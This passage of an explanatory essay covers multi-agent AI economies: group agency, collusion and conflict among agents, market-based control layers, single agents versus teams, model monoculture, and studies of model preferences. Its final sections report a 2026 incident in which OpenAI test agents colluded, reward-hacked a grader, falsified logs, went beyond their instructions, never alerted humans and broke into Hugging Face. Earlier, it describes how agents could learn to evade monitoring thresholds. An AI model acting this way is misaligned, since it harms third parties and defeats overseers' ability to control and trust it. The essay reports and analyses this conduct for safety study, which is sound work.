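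Non-unitary agents may be easier to make safe, because people can read a written goal and test a planner that has no goal of its own. But someone who inspects each part for a dangerous goal might find none, even if the assembled system clearly pursues one.

Philosophers have asked a similar question about groups of people. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that corporations, governments and universities can be agents. As Pauer-Studer (2014) summarises their view, something is an agent if it has a way of acting on its picture of the world and its motivations.

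A group's aims can differ from its members' aims. Suppose the travel company's three agents vote on whether to buy a block of seats in advance. They agree that the company should buy only if demand will rise, the airline will keep to its price and the company can afford the deposit.

| | Will demand rise? | Will the airline keep its price? | Can the company afford the deposit? | Should it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
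| **Flight agent** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Hotel agent** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Spending agent** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's votes are consistent, but the combined votes aren't, because a majority accepts each of the three conditions and yet the vote goes against buying. If the company wants its decisions to follow from its stated reasons, it must let the votes on the conditions decide, and it then buys seats that all three agents voted against. If it then plans its year around selling those seats, it is pursuing an aim that none of the agents has.

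This is an example of the "discursive dilemma". Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that any group with declared purposes will face this dilemma, and will have to resolve it by being rational as a group rather than leaving rationality to its members. He concludes that such groups are subjects with intentions of their own.

On this view, many agents count as one only if they have a suitable way of making decisions. *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* describes this as an accepted procedure for settling on attitudes and reliably pursuing them, while meeting standards of rationality. An automated firm with an orchestrator and a shared record of its decisions could qualify, but a market in which agents merely trade probably wouldn't. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork could take either form, so it might be very capable without being an agent, or it might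 contain several competing group agents.

Some philosophers consider group agency a useful fiction. *Groups as fictional agents* applies the principle that we should attribute no more intelligence to a system than we need to explain its behaviour. The votes and the voting rule fully explain why the company bought the seats, so we may not need to assume a further mind that wanted them. Planners don't have to settle this question if they know what to change. If the company would still buy seats that nobody wanted after replacing all three agents, it should change the rule.

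Group agents may also become fewer and larger, so that an ecosystem that begins with many independent agents ends up with a few very large ones. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that firms stay limited in size partly because people communicate slowly and need supervision. AI agents could weaken both limits. In one economic model they cite, falling organisational costs abruptly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms operating in many industries.

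### How agents fail together

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of failure. *Miscoordination* happens when agents share a goal but still get in each other's way. In one experiment, the researchers trained one model on American rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for ambulances, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. Both rules are sound, but together the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

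*Conflict* happens when agents with different goals leave everyone worse off than necessary. In the GovSim simulations, agents shared a lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even the most advanced models avoided exhausting the resource only 54% of the time.

*Collusion* is co-operation between agents that ought to compete. German petrol stations began using adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. This raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations, and by 9% across all markets with competition. Nobody needed to tell the algorithms to collude. Hadfield and Koh cite research suggesting that such algorithms stop experimenting too soon. An algorithm that tries a lower price, does badly and never tries it again may settle into charging high prices alongside its rivals. Hadfield and Koh add that a company could profit by selling agents that are good at colluding.

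The ambulance and lake experiments used models that are now old, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating. They are less optimistic about conflict and collusion, which arise from the agents' incentives and may get worse as agents become more capable.

They also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures.

| Risk factor | How it causes harm | Example |
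|---|---|---|
| **Information asymmetries** | One agent lacks information that another has, or is deceived by it | A trading agent learned to manipulate a financial benchmark for profit |
| **Network effects** | Small errors spread and grow | A model answered about 96% of questions about news articles correctly at first, but under 60% after eight AI rewrites |
| **Selection pressures** | Training or competition rewards bad traits | GPT-4 agents became less co-operative over successive generations of a game |
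| **Destabilising dynamics** | Agents react to one another in a feedback loop | Trading algorithms drove one another's reactions in the 2010 "flash crash" |
| **Commitment and trust** | Agents can't make credible promises, or make threats that nobody can call off | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system could order a nuclear strike if the country's leaders were incapacitated |
| **Emergent agency** | A group gains goals or abilities that its members lack | Moderation bots on a social network might together shift users' politics (hypothetical) |
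| **Multi-agent security** | Attackers combine agents or turn them against each other | Two models together produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, against under 3% for either alone |

The patchwork hypothesis depends mostly on emergent agency, which had the weakest evidence. In February 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, and they called their discussion of it quite speculative. In the code example, a capable model with strict safeguards did the difficult parts and a weaker model with fewer safeguards did the harmful ones. This comes close to collective agency, but a person had divided up the work, so the harmful goal was that person's.

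The other failures don't require a group to have a mind or general intelligence. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) warns that an agent that wouldn't deceive anyone on its own may still join a coalition that deceives people. The petrol algorithms had much simpler aims and still cost drivers money. So a government that doubts the patchwork hypothesis still has good reason to worry about interacting agents.

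### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade with one another inside a controlled market with four layers of defence. They expect each layer to fail sometimes and rely on the others to catch what it misses.

*Market design* sets the rules and incentives. For example, an agent could have to deposit a bond before taking on a high-stakes job, and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently. If cheating gains the agent $G$ and the overseer catches it with probability $p$, a bond of $B$ removes the incentive to cheat when

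$$pB > G.$$

If cheating is worth $300 and the overseer catches one case in four, the bond must be more than $1,200. If an agent is very hard to catch, the bond would have to be so large that few honest agents could afford it.

*Baseline agent safety* covers the requirements each agent must meet before it may enter the market. One is that authorised people can interrupt the agent and any work it has delegated to others, so the market must keep track of who delegated what to whom.

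*Monitoring and oversight* means looking for problems while the market is running. If agents know that 1,000 transactions a minute will trigger an investigation, they may learn to stop at 999. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose keeping the triggers secret and changing them, as auditors do.

*Regulation* gives courts and governments authority over the market from outside. When many agents contribute to a harm, it may be impossible to say which one is responsible. Company law deals with a similar problem by holding the firm liable instead of each employee, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest doing the same for collectives of agents. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents still lack the identity and registration systems that make it possible to hold people and firms liable. An agent liable in its own name would also need assets that a court could seize.

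Tomašev and colleagues think a network may be easier to govern than a single powerful mind, because overseers can inspect and regulate interactions between agents more easily than the inner workings of a model. That seems right as long as overseers can see those interactions and people or trusted software can understand them.

They acknowledge weaknesses in their plan. The main one is a trade-off between insulation and usefulness, which they call the leakage problem. A market cut off from the internet and the banks would be fairly safe but nearly useless, and every channel that makes it useful is also a possible way out. They would have people approve consequential actions, but a busy network could overwhelm the reviewers. If 10,000 actions a day each took two minutes to check, the market would need about 42 reviewers working eight-hour days. The agents might also learn to manipulate the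 reviewers.

Safety checks also cost money, so careful agents may lose customers to careless ones unless customers will pay extra for a safety certificate. Any central body that can expel agents or halt trading would be a tempting target for powerful people or for the patchwork itself.

Insulating agents has become harder since the paper was written. Personal agents such as Muse and Dots already act for consumers outside any controlled market. A government that wanted to insulate them would now have to take away access that their owners use and like, which is much harder than withholding it from the start.

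### When copies co-ordinate too well

Using a market to control agents assumes that the agents compete. Tomašev and colleagues mention that agents may be copies of a single model, but they treat this as an advantage because copies are less likely to work against each other. In a market, this could be a serious problem because the copies might not compete.

Suppose two sellers' agents each earn $10 a day if both keep prices high and $6 if both cut them. If only one cuts its price, it earns $14 and the other earns $2. Whatever the other agent does, cutting pays better, and that is how competition normally brings prices down. But an agent that knows it is facing a copy of itself may expect the copy to make the same choice. If it thinks this will happen with probability $q$, it expects to earn

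$$10q + 2(1-q)$$

by keeping its price high, and

$$6q + 14(1-q)$$

by cutting it. The high price looks better whenever $q$ is above 0.75. Hammond and colleagues discuss this kind of reasoning, which Douglas Hofstadter called "superrationality", mainly as a way to avoid conflict. Philosophers disagree about whether it is sound, since one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. But customers would pay the higher price as long as the agents reasoned this way, and regulators would find no secret messages because the agents wouldn't need any.

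Copies could also undermine the four layers of defence. If each layer independently misses 10% of attacks, only one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. But if the overseer, the monitoring software and the agents' own safeguards all use the same model, all four layers may share a blind spot. If that blind spot accounts for half of each layer's misses, about one attack in 20 gets through. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on the layers failing in largely unrelated ways.

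Hadfield and Koh make a similar point about honest mistakes. If a thousand different shopping agents misjudge what a product is worth, their high and low estimates will tend to cancel out, but a thousand copies with the same bias can shift the market price.

Still, copies don't always co-operate. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which populations of AI agents played a game where they could help each other or be selfish, and later generations inherited successful strategies. Each agent played against others based on the same model. Agents based on Claude co-operated around 80 to 90% of the time, while those based on Gemini often co-operated less than 60% of the time. These were early models in an artificial game, but the results suggest that co-operation depends on the model's dispositions and not only on how similar the agents are. Copies should also behave less alike if they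 have different owners, instructions and private information.

Markets could reduce the danger by requiring a mixture of models, particularly for overseers and judges. That may be difficult if only a few companies can afford to train the best models. Regulators would at least need to know who owns each agent and which model it runs on. A market with a thousand sellers may have far less competition than it seems to if all their agents run on the same two models.

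## Will one model do everything, or will work be split among many?

The number of models an economy of agents runs on depends largely on whether splitting work is worthwhile. If the merging argument is right, one strong general agent should achieve more than a team with the same amount of computing, and the gap should widen as models improve. Krier expects companies to keep dividing work, mainly because a large model costs too much for easy tasks. These predictions are about accuracy and cost, so researchers can test them.

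The travel company could split the work among three copies of one model, each with different instructions, or among three different models. Most experiments test copies, so they provide evidence about whether teamwork helps, but much less about whether an economy needs many kinds of model.

There are theoretical arguments on both sides. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a single model that learns very different tasks has to compromise between them. In their analysis, its error shrinks with the number of training examples $N$ roughly as $N^{-1/D}$, where $D$ measures how many ways the inputs can vary. If $K$ specialists each handle inputs that vary in fewer ways, $d$, the error shrinks roughly as $K N^{-1/d}$. With a million examples, $D = 20$ and ten specialists with $d = 3$, these formulas give 0.50 for the single model and 0.10 for the specialists. But the analysis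 assumes that tasks almost always reach the right specialist, and that the single model has no information about how the tasks divide up.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, reach the opposite conclusion. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything in a single agent's context, and $M$ the messages that members of a team pass on. Then

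$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M),$$

which means that the messages can't contain more information about the answer than the context they came from. A flight agent might report a cheap flight on Tuesday and leave out that it lands at midnight, which the hotel agent needed to know. This argument assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of its context. Real models overlook things in long documents, and Tran and Kiela accept that a team which filters the material well may then do better.

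### One agent against a team

The best-known result in favour of teams comes from Anthropic's 2025 article *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 sent out helpers running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 to search in parallel. This team beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

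The team also used much more computing power. Anthropic reported that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while agents in general use about 4 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tried to remove that advantage by giving a single agent and four kinds of team the same tools, instructions and computing budget on six sets of tasks. Across 260 configurations, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average, but results varied widely. On financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator scored 63% and a single agent 35%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, a team whose members didn't communicate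 did 70% worse than a single agent.

Judging from the agents' logs, the reason may be that some tasks divide better than others. A financial question divides naturally into regulatory news, company filings and operations, which different agents can research at the same time. Making a wall in Minecraft takes three steps: look up the recipe, move six blocks into place and craft the wall. In one team, one agent researched the recipe and another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third did anything necessary.

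Kim and colleagues derived a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent gets about 45% of tasks right. On software tasks, where a single agent averaged 52%, all four kinds of team did worse. They classified the failures with a taxonomy from Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), which lists 14 ways that teams go wrong. The main groups are badly specified jobs, agents working at cross purposes and inadequate checking.

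Tran and Kiela also found results that favoured single agents. They used questions that require several facts in sequence, and gave every system the same budget of reasoning tokens. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

Teams look even worse with newer models, at least for coding. Zettl and Gosmar (2026), in *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 135 programming tasks, comparing a single call with a team of a planner, a coder and a reviewer. The team cost 3.22 times as much, took 3.24 times as long and solved no more tasks. The protocol that carried messages between the agents added only 7.2 milliseconds per handoff. Nearly all the extra cost came from the model writing more and rereading the same material.

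*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested longer jobs, in which agents had 24 hours to build machine-learning systems for past competitions. Given the same model and time, a single agent matched or beat four elaborate systems other researchers had designed for such work. In a smaller test, a single agent reached medal standard 55.7% of the time and three agents working side by side did so 52.4% of the time, a difference too small to show which is better. When the three agents could also message each other, the figure fell to 33.3%. Only the smaller Gemma 4 seemed to gain from an elaborate system, and even that result was uncertain. The advantage of such systems seems to fade as models improve, as the merging argument predicts.

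These results supersede the older case for teams in coding, a task Anthropic had already warned was a poor fit for them. They don't supersede Anthropic's result on broad searches, because none of them came from that kind of task. Searching in parallel also saves time, up to 90% on complex queries in Anthropic's system, so a customer in a hurry might pay for ten copies of a model even when one could do the same work more slowly.

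The 45% rule has held up less well. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested it on about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. Teams scored 28 points lower than single agents on average. In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. But Yang and Shi used fairly small models, and their planning agent never saw descriptions of the tools, which is a serious flaw. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that the rule applies everywhere, but it is weaker evidence against well-designed teams.

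### A manager against a market

Most of these teams had a manager or a fixed division of labour. In May 2026, Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek* also tested a market. A strong model did 15 tasks alone, then managed three workers on the same tasks. In the market, three models bid for each task, a judge assessed the winner's answer, and another model could try if the first one failed.

| | Average score out of 10 | Total cost | Score on reasoning tasks |
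|---|---|---|---|
| **One model alone** | 7.2 | $1.69 | 5.1 |
| **Manager and workers** | 6.7 | $5.33 | 5.2 |
| **Market** | 7.2 | $1.34 | 7.1 |

The market did well even though the models were bad at judging which tasks they could do. Four of its 15 coding runs never found a worker. Its lead on reasoning came largely from one probability problem, which only the market got right, so the scores could easily change with a different set of tasks.

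The market's main advantage was that it could try again after a failure. Strange Loop Canon attributes the benefit partly to differences between the models, but it is hard to tell how much those differences contributed because the experiment didn't include a single model with the same judge and the same chance to retry.

Ownership is a stronger reason to split work, and it also limits how far copies of a model can merge. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, finds that teams are easiest to justify when their members really have different permissions, models, sensors or owners.

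### Trying the cheap model first

Krier's cost argument doesn't require models to work as a team, since a company can give each task to the cheapest single model that can do it. Suppose a frontier model, one of the most capable available, solves 95% of tasks at $10 each, while a cheap model solves 80% at $1 each. The company tries the cheap model first and passes the tasks it fails to the frontier model, which solves 75% of them because they are harder than average.

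Out of 100 tasks, the cheap model solves 80 and the frontier model solves 15 of the other 20, so together they also reach 95%. The average cost in dollars is

$$1 + 0.2 \times 10 = 3$$

per task, plus the cost of finding out which tasks the cheap model failed. The company saves $7 a task before checking, so the saving disappears once checking costs $7. A person paid $60 an hour would use that up in seven minutes.

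The check also has to be accurate. If it catches only half the cheap model's failures, the frontier model gets 10 tasks instead of 20. The two models then solve 87.5% of tasks, and 10 wrong answers in every 100 go out unnoticed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper Clark summarises in *Import AI 447*, predicts that people's limited capacity to check work will become the main constraint on an economy full of agents.

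Real price differences can be much larger than in this example. In October 2026, Anthropic charged $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5 and $0.50 for Haiku 5.5. Zettl and Gosmar found that Haiku solved 98.7% of simple programming tasks, at about a thirtieth of Opus's cost per solved task. It solved only 52.5% of harder tasks, compared with 90.2% for Opus.

Routing was difficult because it required knowing which tasks were hard. Zettl and Gosmar had Haiku read each task and choose which model should do it. Haiku kept 87% of the harder tasks for itself, and it failed 29% of all the tasks it kept. The combined system solved 71% of tasks, while Opus alone solved 94%. A perfect router would have matched Opus at half the cost per solved task. Liao and colleagues' assumption that routing errors are negligible was therefore badly wrong in this case.

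Dividing each task between the two models worked out worse than giving it all to Opus. Zettl and Gosmar calculate that, if only output tokens matter, a team saves money when

$$f > \frac{\alpha - 1}{\alpha(1-r)}.$$

Here $f$ is the share of the team's output that the cheap model writes, $\alpha$ is how many times more the team writes than a single agent, and $r$ is the cheap model's price divided by the expensive one's. The all-Opus team wrote 2.95 times as much as a single agent, and $r$ was 0.025, so the cheap model had to write at least 68% of the output to break even. As planner and reviewer, Haiku wrote 74%. But it was wordier than Opus in the same roles, which raised $\alpha$ to 4.1 and the threshold to about 78%. The mixed team cost 27% more than Opus alone, and its success rate was 8 percentage points lower.

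*AgentRouter* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for older models such as GPT-4o. A method that tried cheaper models first, and moved up to more expensive ones when needed, kept 96.8% of the frontier model's quality and cut costs by 44.1%. This method can use the cheaper model's answer to decide whether to try another, whereas Zettl and Gosmar's router chose a model based on the task alone. Routing seems most promising where answers are quick to check, as with code that has good tests. It is much less promising for legal advice, where checking may take as long as doing the work.

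### Who supplies the models

Opus and Haiku both come from Anthropic, so a company can split work between them and still depend on one supplier. Few companies supply frontier models. Kim and colleagues' comparison used models from only three, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which each sell models at several levels of ability and price.

Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer an alternative. Brilliantov and colleagues, at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, ran one of these models, Z.ai's GLM 5.2, themselves for most of their experiments. They count both GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, as frontier models. Researchers at an American company therefore find these models good enough for demanding work, though one research project doesn't show how widely American businesses use them. Being able to run such a model should also limit what the leading companies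 can charge for routine work.

### Central plans and local knowledge

Even if a few companies supply the models, many people could still decide how to use them. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner could never run an economy well, because the knowledge needed is scattered among people who know their local circumstances. A shopkeeper, for example, knows which customers will want peppermint ice cream this week, and much of what she knows is hard to write down.

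In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) claim that powerful AI weakens this argument in two ways. It can turn local knowledge into data that headquarters can copy, and it can process much more of that data than a human manager could. They expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

Their model compares a headquarters that owns all of a company's shops, or other assets, with local managers who own one each. Managers who own their shops have more reason to learn about the neighbourhood, because they keep more of the benefit. Headquarters can co-ordinate the shops, but only as many as it can keep track of. If all the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to be better when

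$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of shops and $K$ is the number that headquarters can keep track of. A manager's effort is worth $\lambda$ times as much when headquarters co-ordinates the shops, and $\alpha$ is now the share of that value the manager could get alone.

In a chain of 20 cafés with $\alpha = 0.1$, headquarters might be able to keep track of only five. Central ownership is then guaranteed to be better only if co-ordination makes each manager's effort more than 4.4 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 20, an improvement of just over 11% is enough. But this assumes that local knowledge can move to headquarters. If it can't, Hayek's conclusion still holds in the model, and the managers should own the cafés.

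Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from technology that predates capable AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. The four largest firms' share of American retail has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These cases fit the prediction, but other causes, such as mergers, also make industries more concentrated.

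Several things would still favour local decisions. Rare cases leave little data for a central system to learn from, and some decisions, such as a Mars rover's, can't wait for a distant computer. Privacy laws can stop companies from pooling data, and people may want a human judge or therapist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy if AI keeps improving. That seems plausible where the limits are technical, but laws and preferences needn't weaken as technology improves.

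They also cite experiments in which single agents beat teams as a sign that centralisation could go further. This argument is weaker, because one decision-maker can use many agents, as a café chain's headquarters might, and many independent decision-makers can use the same model, as separately owned cafés might.

Strange Loop Canon applies Hayek's argument to the agents. New copies of a model all know the same things, so a market of them has much less local knowledge to use than a market of people. On this view, markets between agents will become necessary once continual learning makes the copies diverge.

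### Many agents, few minds

A group of agents that all make the same mistakes is not much better than one agent. If errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then $N$ forecasters are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, averaged across four families of models. Ten such copies are worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. In the paper's simulated prediction market, ten honest agents using the same model were right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% that one agent managed by itself.

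Models from different companies also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. By the same formula, the three models would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper suggests this may be because the models learn from much the same internet text, have similar designs and are trained in similar ways on human feedback. Some of the agreement may come from models having already seen the answers to certain questions.

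Correlations like these can overstate how alike the models are. Two perfect forecasters would both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, so their errors would be identical on every toss, and therefore perfectly correlated, even if the forecasters had nothing else in common. Some of the correlation between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini must likewise come from events that would have surprised any forecaster.

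*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a related point about difficulty. Suppose two models always answer easy questions correctly, and each gets 20% of hard questions right, independently of the other. On a test with half easy and half hard questions, each model scores 60%. Someone who ignored difficulty would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 52% of questions, but the actual figure would be 84%. Whether models agree too much therefore depends on how much agreement one should expect given the difficulty of the questions.

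Shared errors still matter to the people they affect, whatever causes them. Suppose five employers each use software that wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, all five will reject only about one good applicant in 3,000. If the employers use the same model and it judges each applicant consistently, all five will reject one in five. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work by Kleinberg and Raghavan showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each employer and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

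Using models of different sizes doesn't guarantee variety either. In Zettl and Gosmar's experiment, Opus alone solved 93.8% of programming runs, and choosing the better of Opus and Haiku for every task would have raised that to only 94.3%. Adding Haiku could save money, but it offered almost no protection against Opus's mistakes.

More variety is possible in principle. *Monoculture Robust Learning* notes that, for many tasks, many equally accurate models disagree about individual cases. A hospital that wants a second opinion on its scans could test candidate models on past cases and choose the one that catches the most of its first model's errors, even if another candidate scores slightly higher overall.

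## Do AI systems pursue ends of their own?

Copies of one model can share aims as well as mistakes. If training leaves a model with an aim that nobody intended, a thousand agents running on it may all have that aim, whoever owns them. Until recently, people argued about this mainly from theory. Since 2025, researchers have measured how consistent models' preferences are. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company without being asked to.

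### Three causes of the same act

Suppose the travel company's agent has to rebook a cancelled flight but isn't allowed to spend the extra $200, so it uses the finance director's login to approve the payment. The agent might have a *standing goal*, such as gaining access, that it pursues across tasks. It might have *pursued its task too far*, treating the spending limit as an obstacle to rebooking the flight. Or it might be *erratic*, in which case using the login was one of many odd things it could have tried. The company could distinguish between these explanations by changing the task and observing what the agent does.

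| What the company does | Standing goal | Task pursued too far | Erratic behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Runs the same job again** | Takes the login again | Takes the login again | Often does something else |
| **Gives it a job that needs no extra access** | Still collects logins | Leaves them alone | Now and then does something odd |
| **Lets it report that the job is impossible** | Takes the login anyway | Usually reports it | Shows no clear change |
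| **Cancels the job** | Tries to keep the access | Drops it | Shows no pattern |

These tests can miss a standing goal if the agent realises that someone is watching and behaves well until they stop. In an intermediate case, training might leave a model with a general tendency to get high scores by any available means. That tendency would appear in many tasks, as a standing goal does, but the agent's goal would change with each task. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation calls such goals context-dependent and argues that they can be dangerous too.

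### What models choose when someone asks

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models choose between two events at a time. They presented each pair in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first, then looked for the utility function that best predicted each model's choices.

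Larger models were more consistent. The largest models showed circular preferences, which a money pump exploits, in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option that their utility function ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

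Some of the preferences were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more averse to having their strongest preferences reversed in the future, although Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that models resist such changes. More reassuringly, larger models mostly disliked outcomes that gave an AI coercive power.

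These questions didn't allow a model to answer that it had no preference. When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave GPT-4o that option in questions comparing lives in 11 countries, it chose "no preference" for every pair. Without the option, it again ranked some nationalities above others. They also gave five leading models an opinion survey. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the results by more than the typical difference between countries.

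Khan and colleagues' experiment seriously weakens the claim about ten American lives. Without a neutral option, even a very faint leaning can produce a neat ranking. However, they retested only one finding, on one model, with a different scoring method, and a model can be indifferent between nationalities and still have consistent preferences. Their result doesn't settle whether larger models have more orderly preferences in general. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the preferences from the models' internal activity, which suggests that the preferences don't come only from how the questions were worded.

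Both studies used models that are now old, and both recorded models' answers about what they would choose. They provide some evidence that training can produce orderly preferences, but very little that a model will make an effort to satisfy them.

### Whether failures point in one direction

A model with a wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by dividing a model's error into two parts,

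$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance},$$

where bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. They call the share of the error that comes from variance its *error-incoherence*. If a travel agent always books a flight two days late, its squared error is 4, all of it bias, and its incoherence is 0. If it books two days early half the time and two days late the other half, its squared error is also 4, but all of that is variance and its incoherence is 1.

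Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on science, programming and safety, usually taking at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their failures were. This held even among repeated attempts at the same question: longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent. In one family of models, larger models were more coherent on easy questions but no more coherent, and perhaps less, on the hardest ones.

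The paper concludes that future AI may cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal. This is a useful correction to the assumption that a capable system must have consistent aims, but the paper's measure of incoherence has limits. If a better model cut its squared bias from 30 to 10 and its variance from 30 to 20, its incoherence would rise from 50% to 67% even though both kinds of error had fallen. The measure is also based on results rather than aims, so an agent that always wanted to cheat could look incoherent if it tried a different way each time and failed differently.

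Hägele and colleagues also concluded that their results made it more important to study *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. A few months later, OpenAI's agents did this on a very large scale.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone, in a test environment without internet access. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

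An agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help on an internal service that the test environments shared, and other agents found it and replied. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, reconstructed what followed. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents reached Hugging Face's production systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. The model's weights never left OpenAI's computers.

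The agents were trying to learn how the test's grader worked and how to fool it, and they looked to Hugging Face for records that might help. They didn't need to steal the answers, because they had already found a way to work out the codes without doing the tasks. But they had read that the grader would also check how they got each code. Platformer, a technology newsletter, had described the motive wrongly since July and corrected itself after METR's report.

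The agents were mistaken about the grader too. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had found the code, so they could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed without the intrusion.

METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 had a broader interest in credentials and shared infrastructure, and 21 wanted to help other agents.

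OpenAI explains the incident as a by-product of trying to pass the test. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication and probing for hidden files had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded this kind of cheating. The agents had therefore learned to look for workarounds, and they had no good way to give up.

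That explanation fits the evidence better than erratic behaviour does, because hundreds of agents worked for days towards the same end, even though many individual steps were confused. It also fits better than a standing goal of escaping human control. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found clear evidence of small-scale falsification in about 7% of the records. But in the cases METR saw, the agents falsified records to deceive the automated grader, and they reasoned about hiding from people only rarely and weakly.

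But the agents also went beyond their instructions, which made clear that each agent should use only the specified flaw. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so. The agents pursued a high score against the evident wishes of the people who had set the test. This is the intermediate case, in which an agent pursues an aim that came from training and that no user chose.

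The agents searched for credentials and wider access, as instrumental convergence predicts for agents with a difficult task. There is less evidence of self-preservation, since some agents deliberately ended their own runs, or risked crashing them, so that others could learn something about the grader.

These findings are provisional. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) points out that the three investigators had six days to examine well over a thousand long transcripts. The investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the intrusion, and they could not question the main model. The investigation period ended on 13 July, before the agents gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

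### Who acted?

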